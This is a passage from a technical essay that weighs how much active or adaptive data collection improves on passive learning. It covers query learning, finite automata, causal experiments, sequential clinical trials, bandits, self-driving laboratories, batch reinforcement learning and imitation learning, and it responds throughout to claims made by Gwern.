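However, answering one region query can take far more work than providing one label. A person who judges messages individually might have to read 250,000 of them to confirm that they are all spam. Kontonis and colleagues argue that checking a simple region can be much easier than labelling everything in it. This is plausible for an expert who can state a general rule, but less so for a user who recognises spam only on sight.

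### Any yes-or-no question

Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Interactive Learning* (2022), let the learner ask any yes-or-no question. They prove that for every class without an infinite VCL tree, the error on each fixed problem falls at least as fast as e^(−n). For linear rules, the error of a learner that can only pick from a pool may fall only slightly faster than 1/n. They also cite a 1993 result by Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis which implies that, with arbitrary questions, every class of finite VC dimension, including bands, has an exponential gain even in the worst case.

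The learner uses bisection. It lists every labelling of its pool that the rules allow, asks whether the correct one is in the first half of the list, and repeats this with the half that contains it until one labelling is left. Linear rules with 100 weights can label 100,000 messages in up to about 10³³⁹ ways, so about 1,130 questions are enough. A passive learner would need on the order of 100,000 labels to reach an error of 0.1%.

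Nobody could answer a question about a list that long. The theorem is more useful as a limit on what questions can achieve, because it covers every kind of question with two possible answers. If a class has an infinite VCL tree, no such question can improve the guaranteed rate.

### Images halfway between a 5 and a 7

Even simple membership queries can be too hard for people. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang reported a promising method for training small neural networks. Fitting a network with one hidden layer of threshold units is NP-hard from examples alone, but Baum had proved that a learner with membership queries can fit such networks in polynomial time if they have up to four hidden units.

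In 1992 researchers tried the approach on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. The problem, according to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), was that the learner typically asked about a blur midway between a "5" and a "7", and people gave very inconsistent answers.

Bisection causes the problem because it looks for the point where one label changes to the other by asking about inputs halfway between two examples. An image halfway between two digits usually isn't a digit, and the average of two messages' word counts rarely matches anything a person would write. The problem doesn't arise when the answer comes from a laboratory measurement or a computer program, which can return a result for an input that means nothing to a person.

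### What noise leaves of the gain

A learner that can make up messages can also avoid searching for a rare class, provided that every label is correct. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the rule flags only a small fraction p of messages. The learner can ask about points extremely far from the centre, which the rule flags in nearly half of all directions.

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* shows that this shortcut is fragile. In many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian data lie at about the same distance from the centre, so the labels everywhere else could be meaningless and add almost nothing to the best rule's error. A learner that has to allow for this must search among typical messages, which takes about 1/p questions.

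The paper's algorithm therefore starts with random questions to estimate p. If p is below about ε, it returns a filter that flags nothing. Otherwise it tries a range of guesses for the boundary's distance from the centre. For each guess, it finds a rough direction for the boundary and refines it in rounds of about d questions about made-up messages near the current boundary. Each round reduces the error in the direction by a constant factor. At the end, the algorithm compares the resulting filters and keeps the best one. The total number of questions is about

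min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × a power of log(1/ε).

The learner therefore has to search only once and needs about 1/p + d labels, whereas with a pool of ordinary size it needs about d/p. For 1,000 features and p = 0.1%, that is 2,000 labels compared with a million, though both figures omit large logarithmic factors. If someone supplies a few random flagged messages, the learner can skip the search, which removes the 1/p term.

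The algorithm tolerates arbitrary errors in the labels, but its guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because the finished filter's error is only guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of ν, plus ε. The method also relies on knowing that the data are Gaussian.

Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, considers learning without any such knowledge. Neither the distribution of examples nor the labels have to follow any pattern, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Feldman proves that if a computer can learn a class efficiently in this setting with membership queries, it can also do so without them. The learner can draw a random sample and look for the rule that fits it best. Labels outside the sample don't affect which rule fits best, so a program designed to use membership queries will work just as well if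 its queries about examples outside the sample get invented answers.

The theorem concerns which classes a computer can learn in a reasonable time. The learner in the proof uses on the order of d/ε² random labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, so membership queries might still reduce the number of labels by a limited factor. The theorem's conclusion changes if every string of bits is equally likely. Feldman shows that membership queries then make some otherwise infeasible classes feasible to learn, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

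### When questions save computation

Finite automata are the classic case where membership queries make learning feasible. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. A keypad lock works this way. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that learning such machines from random examples is as hard as breaking several well-known public-key cryptosystems.

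Dana Angluin found an efficient method that uses two kinds of question, neither of which is enough on its own. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the machine to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a string on which the guess is wrong.

*Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) illustrates the method with a machine that accepts a string if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner keeps a list of strings that lead to different states. It can tell that b and bb lead to different states because adding another b to each gives bb, which is rejected, and bbb, which is accepted. When the learner finds no more states, it builds a guess and presents it to the teacher. If the guess is wrong,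 the learner uses binary search on the teacher's counterexample to find the letter at which the guess goes wrong, which reveals a new state. Learning a machine with m states therefore takes at most m guesses.

For a machine with 100 states and a two-letter alphabet, Worrell's bound is about 31,000 membership queries if no counterexample is longer than 1,000 letters. By the standard bound for passive learning, about 100,000 random labelled strings contain enough information to predict such a machine with 1% error. The two numbers are not very different, but the queries let a computer find the machine in a reasonable time.

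Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that, under similar cryptographic assumptions, general Boolean formulas and combinations of several automata remain infeasible to learn even with membership queries.

### Experiments as questions about causes

A passive learner with enough labels and computing time would eventually succeed at all these problems. But even unlimited passive data may not be enough to find out what causes what.

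Suppose a mail company notices that users who often click "unsubscribe" also receive more spam. Spammers may learn from the clicks that an address is in use, or receiving more spam may lead people to click more often. Suppose half of all users click often, and clicking often raises the chance of receiving heavy spam from 20% to 80%. The company would see the same figures if half of all users received heavy spam, and heavy spam raised the chance of clicking often from 20% to 80%, so even a billion records would not show which explanation is right.

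An experiment can distinguish the two explanations. The company picks users at random and asks some to click on every such link and the rest never to click. If clicking causes the spam, about 80% of the first group and 20% of the second will receive heavy spam. If the spam causes the clicking, the figure will be about 50% in both groups. A few dozen users are enough to tell the difference. Records of a similar experiment that someone else ran would also work, so the learner needs data from an intervention but doesn't have to choose the intervention.

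Observation sometimes reveals the direction of causation. If two variables are unrelated overall but are related among cases that share the same value of a third, then both cause the third. In many other situations, observation only narrows the possibilities to a set of causal diagrams that fit the data equally well.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments are needed to find the whole diagram for N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no strategy can succeed with fewer, even one that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables, log₂ N + 1 are enough when N is a power of two. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

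The smaller number comes from giving each variable a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. One more round, without any intervention, shows which pairs are directly connected.

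Randomising 512 variables at once is rarely practical. If an experimenter can manage only 16 at a time, the number of experiments rises to 191. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each experiment provides enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. Their count therefore covers the number of different experiments, but not how many patients, users or cells each one requires.

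## Planning queries in advance or adapting them to the answers

A researcher can write down all eleven experiments for mapping the causes among 1,024 variables before running any of them. In bisection, by contrast, each question depends on the previous answer. In an essay, Gwern treats both methods as evidence for the value of choosing actions. The essay's examples also include Latin squares and blocking, which balance an experiment by "deciding in advance" which subjects get which treatment.

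Only a learner that chooses each query based on earlier answers resembles an agent. If the queries are fixed in advance, a person can write them and a passive learner can train on the results. The argument for agents therefore depends on how much adapting the queries improves on a good fixed plan.

### From a fixed grid to bisection

Suppose the cut-off filter can make up messages with any score between 0 and 1, and its cut-off must be within 0.001 of the true one. With random messages, this takes about 1,500 labels for 95% confidence. A fixed plan of 499 evenly spaced messages guarantees this accuracy, because the true cut-off must lie in a gap 0.002 wide and the filter can choose the midpoint. Bisection, which uses each answer to choose the next message, needs nine labels.

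The learner can also combine planning with adapting. It can ask 22 evenly spaced questions, then use the answers to place 22 more in the gap that contains the cut-off.

| Rounds of questions | Questions per round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed grid) | 499 | 499 |
| 2 | 22 | 44 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 9 (bisection) | 1 | 9 |

Bisection saves 490 questions compared with the grid. Looking at the answers just once, between two rounds of questions, saves 455, and a person could do that. Further rounds save at most 35 more questions and take longer. If every answer takes a day and questions can run side by side, the grid takes one day, two rounds take two days and bisection takes nine.

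### Where a fixed plan is nearly as good

For many numerical problems, even choosing every query based on the earlier answers gains almost nothing in the worst case. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average temperature over a day from 24 readings, and knows only that the temperature never changes faster than one degree an hour. Averaging readings taken in the middle of each hour gives an estimate within 0.25 degrees of the truth. Choosing the time of each reading based on earlier ones cannot guarantee a smaller error.

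The general theorem concerns an unknown function from a known set that is convex (the average of any two members is also a member) and symmetric (if f is a member, so is −f). If each measurement and the desired answer are linear in the function, as a single reading and an average are, some fixed plan has at most twice the worst-case error of the best deterministic adaptive method with the same number of measurements. Heinrich (2023), in *Randomized Complexity of Parametric Integration and the Role of Adaption I*, credits this result to Gal and Micchelli and to Traub and Woźniakowski, with earlier partial results by Bakhvalov.

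The proof builds the fixed plan from the measurements the adaptive method would make if every result were zero. If two functions f and g in the set give the same results on those measurements, then h = (f − g)/2 and −h are also in the set and give only zeros. The adaptive method can't tell h from −h, so on one of them its error is at least half the distance between the true answers for f and g. The fixed plan can return the answer for any function in the set that fits its results, so its error is at most the whole distance.

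If the answer is a single number, the fixed plan can return the midpoint of the possible answers, which removes the factor of two. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Adaptive quadrature* credits Bakhvalov with proving in 1971 that adapting does not help numerical integration under these assumptions.

The theorem doesn't apply to cut-offs because they do not form a convex set. The average of a cut-off at 0.4 and one at 0.6 equals one half between those points, so it isn't a cut-off. Functions with a jump or kink at an unknown point don't form a convex set either. *The power of adaption for approximating functions with singularities* (Plaskota, Wasilkowski and Zhao, 2008) considers functions that are smooth except at one unknown point. If the functions have r continuous derivatives elsewhere, the average absolute error of the paper's adaptive method falls as 1/nʳ after n samples, while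 no fixed plan can do better than 1/n. With r = 3 and ignoring constants, an error of one in a million takes 100 adaptive samples or a million planned ones.

With more than one such point, adapting loses its worst-case advantage, because two jumps can enclose a stretch so narrow that every sample misses it. For any fixed function with finitely many such points, adapting still gives the faster rate in the long run.

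Gwern's claim that adaptive techniques can improve numerical integration is true for only some sets of functions. *Numerical integration of peak functions* (Novak and Roschmann, 1996) found that adapting has a large benefit for positive functions with a single peak and none for functions that only rise or only fall.

### What randomness and lopsided sets change

Adaptation can also help when the set is convex but not symmetric. *On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) gives an example that is essentially a branching tree with a non-negative number at every node. The numbers add up to at most 1, and no node's number is larger than its parent's. An adaptive learner starts at the top and can skip everything below a small number, because the numbers there can't be larger. Its error after n measurements is at most 1/(n + 3), while the error of a fixed plan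 is at least on the order of 1/(√n log n). For 10,000 measurements, these bounds are about 0.0001 and 0.001.

The theorem fails for randomised methods, even on symmetric sets. Its proof relies on a function that one particular list of measurements fails to detect, but a randomised method draws a different list each time. Whether adapting could help such methods by more than a constant factor was an open question until 2023, when Heinrich proved that it can. Heinrich's proof uses the problem of estimating the average of every row in a large table from a limited number of entries, and the analysis relies on a randomised method for estimating how large the entries are.

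The gap in that example can reach about n^(1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly threefold at n = 10,000 measurements. Heinrich raised it to n^(1/2), or a hundredfold at the same n, in *Randomized Complexity of Vector-Valued Approximation* (2023). For a problem whose answer is a single number, Heinrich found a gap of up to about n^(1/4), or tenfold, in *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem* (2024). Krieg and colleagues report an example by other researchers with a gap of nearly n, although the number of unknown values in it grows exponentially with n.

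The gap cannot be much larger. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2026) prove in *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* that for any bounded convex set, adapting and randomising together reduce the error by at most a factor of 27n, compared with a fixed plan that makes 2n − 1 measurements. The bound is loose for practical purposes, but it rules out an exponential gain where a fixed plan's error falls as 1/n, because an adaptive method's error can then fall no faster than about 1/n². Ignoring constants, adapting might reduce the measurements needed for an error of one in a million from a million to a thousand, whereas an exponential gain would reduce them to about twenty.

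### Weak signals in noise

Suppose a receiver has to find a few active frequencies among many. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of all the frequencies' strengths, plus noise, and the squared weights can sum to at most 1. A fixed plan with random weights seems wasteful, because it puts most of its weight on inactive frequencies. An adaptive plan could estimate roughly where the active ones are and then concentrate its weight there.

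Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, call the belief that this must work far better a "folk theorem" and prove it wrong. With n frequencies, of which k are active, and m measurements with noise variance σ², the average squared error per frequency for the worst signals is about

fixed plan: (k/m) · log(n/k) · σ²

any adaptive plan: at least (1/7) · (k/m) · σ², when k is large.

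Adapting can therefore remove at most the logarithm, apart from constants. With a million frequencies, 100 of them active, the logarithm is about nine. If the learner could find the active frequencies with half its measurements and use the other half to measure them, the error would fall by a further factor of about 5,000.

The learner can't make that second saving on the hardest signals, because they are so weak that it uses up its measurements finding them. This happens when the active frequencies have a strength of about σ√(n/m). In a simulation with 512 frequencies, one of them active, and 128 measurements, the error of two adaptive methods dropped rapidly once the signal rose above a threshold of this kind. So adapting helps a great deal when early answers are clear enough to guide later questions. Arias-Castro and colleagues add that adaptation may be impractical for wideband radio,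 because the receiver would need almost instant feedback.

A related problem has no measurement noise, but the "silent" entries are only approximately zero. Indyk, Price and Woodruff (2011), in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery*, reduced the number of measurements for a fixed relative accuracy from about k log(n/k) to k log log(n/k). For n/k = 10,000, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, the number of measurements per large entry falls from 13 to about four. Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, proved that the double logarithm is necessary. A learner limited to R rounds needs at least on the order of R(log n)^(1/R) measurements, so the number of rounds limits the gain here too.

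### Trials that stop early

Gwern also cites clinical trials, which can often stop after a fraction of the planned number of patients. The classic method for this is Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s. Suppose a drug cures either 50% or 60% of patients. A trial with the number of patients fixed in advance needs about 265 to determine which, with a 5% chance of error either way.

Wald's test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each cure multiplies the score by 1.2, because a cure is 1.2 times as likely at 60% as at 50%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.8. The trial stops when the score passes 19 or falls below 1/19. This takes about 130 patients on average, half as many as the fixed trial. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer patients on average under either hypothesis.

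Requiring more certainty increases the saving, but only up to about fourfold in this example. The saving can exceed that if the drug works much better than anyone planned for. If the drug cures 90% of patients, the score passes 19 after about 21 patients. But some trials run longer than the fixed one would, because the basic test doesn't limit their length.

The test uses results only to determine when to stop. A nurse with a pocket calculator can apply it, and the protocol can specify every possible decision before the first patient arrives.

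Dividing patients between treatments offers a similarly limited gain. If the results of two treatments vary from patient to patient with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the most precise comparison assigns patients in proportion to those deviations. Compared with an even split, this reduces the number of patients needed by a factor of

2(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (σ₁ + σ₂)².

With two treatments, the factor is 1 when the standard deviations are equal, 1.25 when one is three times the other, and never more than 2. This fits Gwern's statement that gains of 50% or more are possible, although the saving with two treatments is at most 50%. The gain can be larger with more treatments, but it remains a constant factor. Achieving it also requires no adaptation if earlier studies or a small pilot have measured the standard deviations.

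Adapting can help even when every part of a problem looks equally difficult. *Active-LATHE* (Zhang, Tandon and Tan, 2021) studies variables linked in a tree, where each pair of neighbours has the same correlation. The task is to find which variables are neighbours. A passive learner samples every variable equally often. The paper's method does the same for most of its samples, then uses the rest to test the links that the data so far happen to support least.

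Adapting queries to earlier answers is like repairing a dam with bricks of random heights. The flood enters at the lowest point, so it helps to save some bricks for the places where the first ones turned out short. For correlations of at least 0.8, the chance of inferring the wrong tree falls faster, with an exponent at least 40% larger. In the long run, the method therefore needs about 29% fewer samples for the same reliability.

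### Finding the best option or losing little on the way

A *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. In the standard version, a choice does not affect the options' later payoffs. A learner may want to identify the best option by the end or to lose as little as possible along the way. The value of adapting choices to earlier results differs between these two goals.

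When two options have equally variable payoffs, splitting trials evenly gives the most precise comparison, so adapting helps only by stopping early. With many options, the benefit depends on how close the rivals are. Distinguishing an option from the best takes about 1/Δ² trials of each, where Δ is the difference in their average payoffs. Suppose that among 100 options, one rival trails the best by 0.01 and the other 98 trail it by 0.1. An even plan must give every option the 10,000 trials that the closest rival requires, a million in total. An adaptive learner can drop the 98 after about 100 trials each, so it needs about 30,000 in total. But if all 99 rivals trail by 0.01, the adaptive learner also needs about a million. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

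Adapting to the answers can, however, greatly reduce losses during learning. Suppose two treatments cure 50% and 60% of patients, and doctors will treat 10,000 people. Splitting them evenly gives 5,000 people the worse treatment, which means 500 fewer cures on average than if everyone got the better one. If the doctors instead split only the first 530 patients evenly and give everyone else whichever treatment did better, they choose the wrong one about 1% of the time and lose about 36 cures on average. The losses from an even split grow in proportion to the number of patients, but Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that those of a good adaptive rule grow only with the logarithm of that number.

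Gwern is right that an adaptive bandit method loses much less than any fixed plan, but it doesn't follow that the method is also better at finding the best option, as the essay claims. A method that keeps its losses logarithmic tries the worse treatment only about log T times among T patients, so its chance of misjudging that treatment falls only as a power of 1/T. If the patients are split evenly between the treatments, the chance falls exponentially in T. In a 2009 paper that Gwern cites here, Bubeck and colleagues proved that lower losses during the experiment force a larger error in the final recommendation. Methods designed only to find the best option avoid this conflict, and they can beat an even split when the other options are not equally good.

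### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory uses a program to select experiments and robots to carry them out. Most rely on *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then picks an experiment that has a good predicted outcome or could provide a lot of information.

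Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how much this accelerates materials research. Their *acceleration factor* compares the number of experiments needed to reach a chosen level of performance:

AF = experiments with the reference method / experiments with the adaptive method.

A review of 63 benchmarks from 42 studies of self-driving laboratories found that they accelerated research by a median factor of 6, though claims range from 2 to 1,000. Only 40% of the 111 publications the review found on these laboratories reported a benchmark, and laboratories with disappointing results may have been less inclined to report one.

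A second measure, the *enhancement factor*, divides the adaptive method's best result by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. It usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension (a quantity the laboratory can vary, such as a temperature or the share of an ingredient). With enough experiments, the reference method's best result becomes as good as the adaptive method's.

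The acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of dimensions. One reason is that random search, the most common baseline, gets much slower. If a good recipe requires each quantity to fall within a particular tenth of its range, random search needs about seven experiments to have an even chance of success with one quantity, 69 with two and 690,000 with six. In adaptive measurement of a boundary, by contrast, the gain almost disappeared in a hundred dimensions. But that learner had to map the whole boundary, while a laboratory needs only one good recipe.

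Most of the benchmarks are retrospective: the program chooses from a table of experiments that someone has already done. In one such test, on 2,121 catalysts varying along six dimensions, adaptive selection needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random sampling. In a simulation of palladium films based on experimental data, 100 adaptive steps did as well as 10,000 random ones. In two other computer searches, adaptive selection was 3 times faster than random selection at finding battery electrolytes and 15 times faster at finding catalysts that turn nitrogen into ammonia.

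Random sampling is a weak baseline because it doesn't spread experiments evenly, as a planned design would. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from better planning instead of from reacting to results. A physical experiment on solar cells was more informative because it compared Bayesian optimisation with Latin hypercube sampling, a fixed design that spreads experiments evenly over the range of every quantity. Within 85 process conditions, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing films as the fixed design.

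Human researchers also adapt, since they look at one day's results before planning the next day's experiments. An acceleration factor of 6 over random sampling therefore doesn't mean that a self-driving laboratory needs one-sixth as many experiments as a chemist. Adesiji and colleagues call human-directed sampling the state of the art outside self-driving laboratories, but comparisons with it take a lot of time and depend on who makes the decisions. Experiment counts also often leave out the experiments that people run beforehand to decide which quantities to vary and over what range.

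## Learning to act from recorded behaviour or from one's own

A self-driving laboratory can run any experiment on its list at any time, whatever it ran before. A robot arm learning to grip has less freedom, because it must grip a cup before it can learn what happens when it lifts one.

Researchers model such tasks as decision problems. At each step the learner is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, may receive a reward and moves to another state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and the *horizon* H is its number of steps. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Here, ε measures how far a policy's average total reward falls short of the best possible. A passive learner has only recordings of episodes that someone else's policy produced, while an active learner produces its own episodes. It usually learns from them by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions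 more likely if they led to reward.

### A ten-digit lock

Suppose a lock opens when someone enters the right ten digits in order. A red light comes on at the first wrong digit, and the attempt fails.

A random attempt opens the lock with a probability of one in 10 billion, so a passive learner needs about 10 billion random recordings to expect to see it open. From a million recordings, the learner can still work out roughly the first six digits, because about 100,000 get past the first digit and about one gets past the sixth, but it learns nothing about the last three.

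An active learner enters the digits it already knows and then tries a new one. It can be wrong at most nine times at each of the ten steps, so it needs at most 91 attempts to open the lock, and 46 on average. This strategy relies on the red light. If the lock gave no signal until the whole code was entered, all wrong codes would look alike and the learner would need about five billion attempts on average, as in the search for one phishing message.

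| Source of data | Attempts or tests needed |
|---|---|
| Recordings of random attempts | about 10 billion |
| The learner's own attempts, each building on the last | at most 91 |
| Tests of single digits by a locksmith who can set the lock to any step | at most 90 |
| Recordings of someone who knows the code | 1 |

The locksmith doesn't need to adapt, because all 90 tests can be written down in advance. Random recordings are poor because they almost never reach the later steps. Both the locksmith and the person with the code avoid that problem.

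### Recording policies chosen in advance

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this example into a general theorem. Someone has to choose the recording policy before knowing anything about the problem, and the policy can depend only on the current state. With S states and A actions, the number of recorded episodes needed in the worst case is at least on the order of

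A^min(S−1, H) / ε².

The number needed for active exploration grows only polynomially in S, A and H. The lock has 10 actions and 11 states (one for each of its ten steps and one for a failed attempt), so the first factor is 10¹⁰.

For any recording policy, the proof constructs a lock that the policy rarely opens. The correct action in each state is the one the policy takes least often, with probability at most 1/A, so a recorded episode gets through all H steps with probability at most 1/A^H. Opening the lock gives a noisy reward that averages either 2ε or −2ε. The learner has to find out which, because it should open the lock only if the average is positive. Only episodes that open the lock provide evidence, and because the reward is noisy, the learner needs about 1/ε² of them. For the ten-digit lock, with ε at 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound in the proof is about 200 billion episodes.

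Choosing every action with equal probability is the best recording policy in the worst case, since any other policy takes some action less often. Xiao and colleagues also prove that learning from such random recordings matches the lower bound, up to factors polynomial in S, A and H. Passive learning is therefore practical when the number of states or the horizon is small. With five states and ten actions, the lower bound is only 10,000/ε², even if an episode lasts a thousand steps.

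In bandit problems, an agent can try any option without first having to reach a particular state, and Xiao and colleagues remark that passive and active data collection are similarly effective there. The exponential gap also disappears if the data collector can start from any state and try any action, as the locksmith does. A simulator often makes this possible.

### When a free choice of states isn't enough

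Testing every action in every state works only if there are few enough states and actions. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considers problems with infinitely many actions, in which the long-run value of each action is a weighted sum of known features. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is just below 1. The data collector must fix a plan in advance, but the learner then sees the exact rewards and transition probabilities for every action in the plan, as if it had infinite data.

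In the hard example, each action is a direction in d-dimensional space. Directions close to a secret one may earn a reward, and all others earn nothing. A fixed plan has to include a direction close to every possible secret direction, which takes on the order of (1/(1−γ))^d actions. But each action also moves the learner to a particular state with a probability that depends on the angle between that action and the secret direction. After trying d different directions, an online learner can calculate the secret one, and one more action shows whether it earns a reward.

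With γ = 0.99 and d = 20, Zanette's bound is about three trillion actions for a fixed plan, compared with 21 for the online learner. The online learner can choose its first 20 actions in advance, so it needs to look at the results only once, before choosing the last. The difficulty also depends on the task having no fixed end. If the task ends after H steps and feedback is exact, a fixed plan of d × H queries is enough.

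### Nearly optimal records can still miss the best policy

Xiao and colleagues prove that their exponential bound holds even when the recording policy is known to be nearly optimal. If that policy's reward is within 2ε of the best, learning a policy within ε of the best may still take exponentially many episodes.

This is consistent with the example in which one recording by someone who knows the code is enough. The theorem requires the recorder to choose actions without knowing the problem, whereas someone who knows the code chooses actions that depend on it. A policy can also earn nearly the best reward without going where the best policy goes. Suppose a worker earns 98 of a possible 100 points an episode from ordinary tasks and ignores the lock, which would add the other two. A million recordings of that worker contain no digit of the code, but they are still valuable because a learner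 that copies them earns 98 points at once.

Learning from recordings depends on *coverage*, meaning that the recordings include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across the state-action pairs that the best policy uses, of a pair's frequency under that policy to its frequency in the recordings. This ratio is 10 billion for random attempts at the lock, but ten for a person who remembers the code one time in ten and gives up otherwise. Xiao and colleagues cite several results in which the amount of data needed grows only as a power of this ratio, the number of states and actions, and the horizon.

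Human records often have good coverage because people already know much of what to do. A driver's log shows someone reaching a destination, and a published proof is one that worked. Xiao and colleagues criticise researchers for testing passive methods almost entirely on recordings of a slightly noisy, nearly optimal policy, which they call unrealistic. The criticism is fair for a robot in a new environment, but such recordings are common for tasks that people do well and often. Gwern remarks in an aside that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents well after learning only to predict recorded text.

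Records of human behaviour contain few examples of situations that people rarely meet, such as an engine failing in flight, or of methods that work better than the ones people use.

### How a copy's mistakes add up

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the usual guarantees for passive learning don't apply, because the policy's actions affect which states it reaches.

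Suppose an agent trained to copy an expert's recorded behaviour chooses wrongly in 0.1% of the states the expert visits. If a mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, the recordings don't show how to recover, and it may act wrongly for the rest of the episode. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about five steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. The total error grows roughly with the square of the length of the task.

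Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train over several episodes and gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. The expert can then demonstrate what to do in the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. They proved stronger guarantees, including that the learner's error grows only in proportion to the horizon if it can recover from each mistake straight away. They tested the methods on a racing game and Mario Bros.

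Foster, Block and Misra weakened this case for interaction in 2024 by showing that a learner copying an expert can avoid the extra error of a long horizon if it maximises the probability it assigns to the expert's actions. A simple version of the argument is to count whole episodes instead of steps. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses among a million policies that include the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert at any step in more than 1% of episodes will probably contradict at least one of the first few hundred recordings. About 1,700 recordings are enough to rule out all such policies with 95% confidence, whether an episode has ten steps or a thousand.

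The result holds only if the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. The class must also not become richer as the horizon grows, and it doesn't if one network makes the choice at every step. The total reward must stay within a fixed range, because the loss grows in proportion to the horizon if every extra step adds reward that the copy could lose. When all these conditions are met, interaction with the expert can't improve the worst-case guarantee without further assumptions.

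The argument also applies only when the copy can match the expert's actions exactly, as it can with the next word or a chess move but not with a steering angle. For continuous actions like steering, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert acts smoothly and the physical system tends to settle after a disturbance. An error that grows by 10% at each step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

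The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two systems, each with its own expert. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, and a policy that imitates the expert well in one makes the other unstable. For systems that are stable without control, the result covers only smooth policies that react to the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on that state. In simulations, the researchers reduced the errors by having the policy commit to several actions at a time. If the system may be unstable without control, however, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in the errors.

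Better recordings can keep a copying agent's errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain copying works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show how to obtain such data in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, which pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert corrects it. They prove that this prevents exponential error growth if the expert can recover from small disturbances.

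In a simulated running task, large enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert. In a simulated humanoid task, those methods sometimes did worse, partly because early versions of the learner led them into unhelpful states. So recordings of even an excellent expert can be inadequate, but a fixed procedure for collecting data may solve the problem.

### A passive agent with an active agent's data

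In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled the movement. Only the kitten in control developed normal visual skills. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a version of this experiment for neural networks. An active agent learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. A passive agent with the same design but different random starting weights trained on the active agent's data, in the same order, without choosing any actions.

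The passive agents generally did far worse than the active ones across 57 games. After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in, on average, more than 75% of the recorded states.

Each agent estimates the future reward of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The recordings mostly contain actions that the active agent preferred, so both agents have little data for estimating the others. When the active agent overestimates an action, it tries that action, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. The passive agent never tries the action during training, so its error remains and can lead it to choose the wrong action when it plays.

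Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent took more random actions, which gave the recordings better coverage.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.
- When the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates for all actions, including those missing from the recordings, the gap shrank greatly and in some games disappeared.

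These agents also use their own estimates of later rewards as training targets, which can amplify errors. Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets stopped it from overestimating those rewards but closed only a little of the performance gap between the two.

In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent, which then stopped learning and kept playing to supply data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though its data came from the same policy it had started with. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on "(almost) any fixed data distribution".

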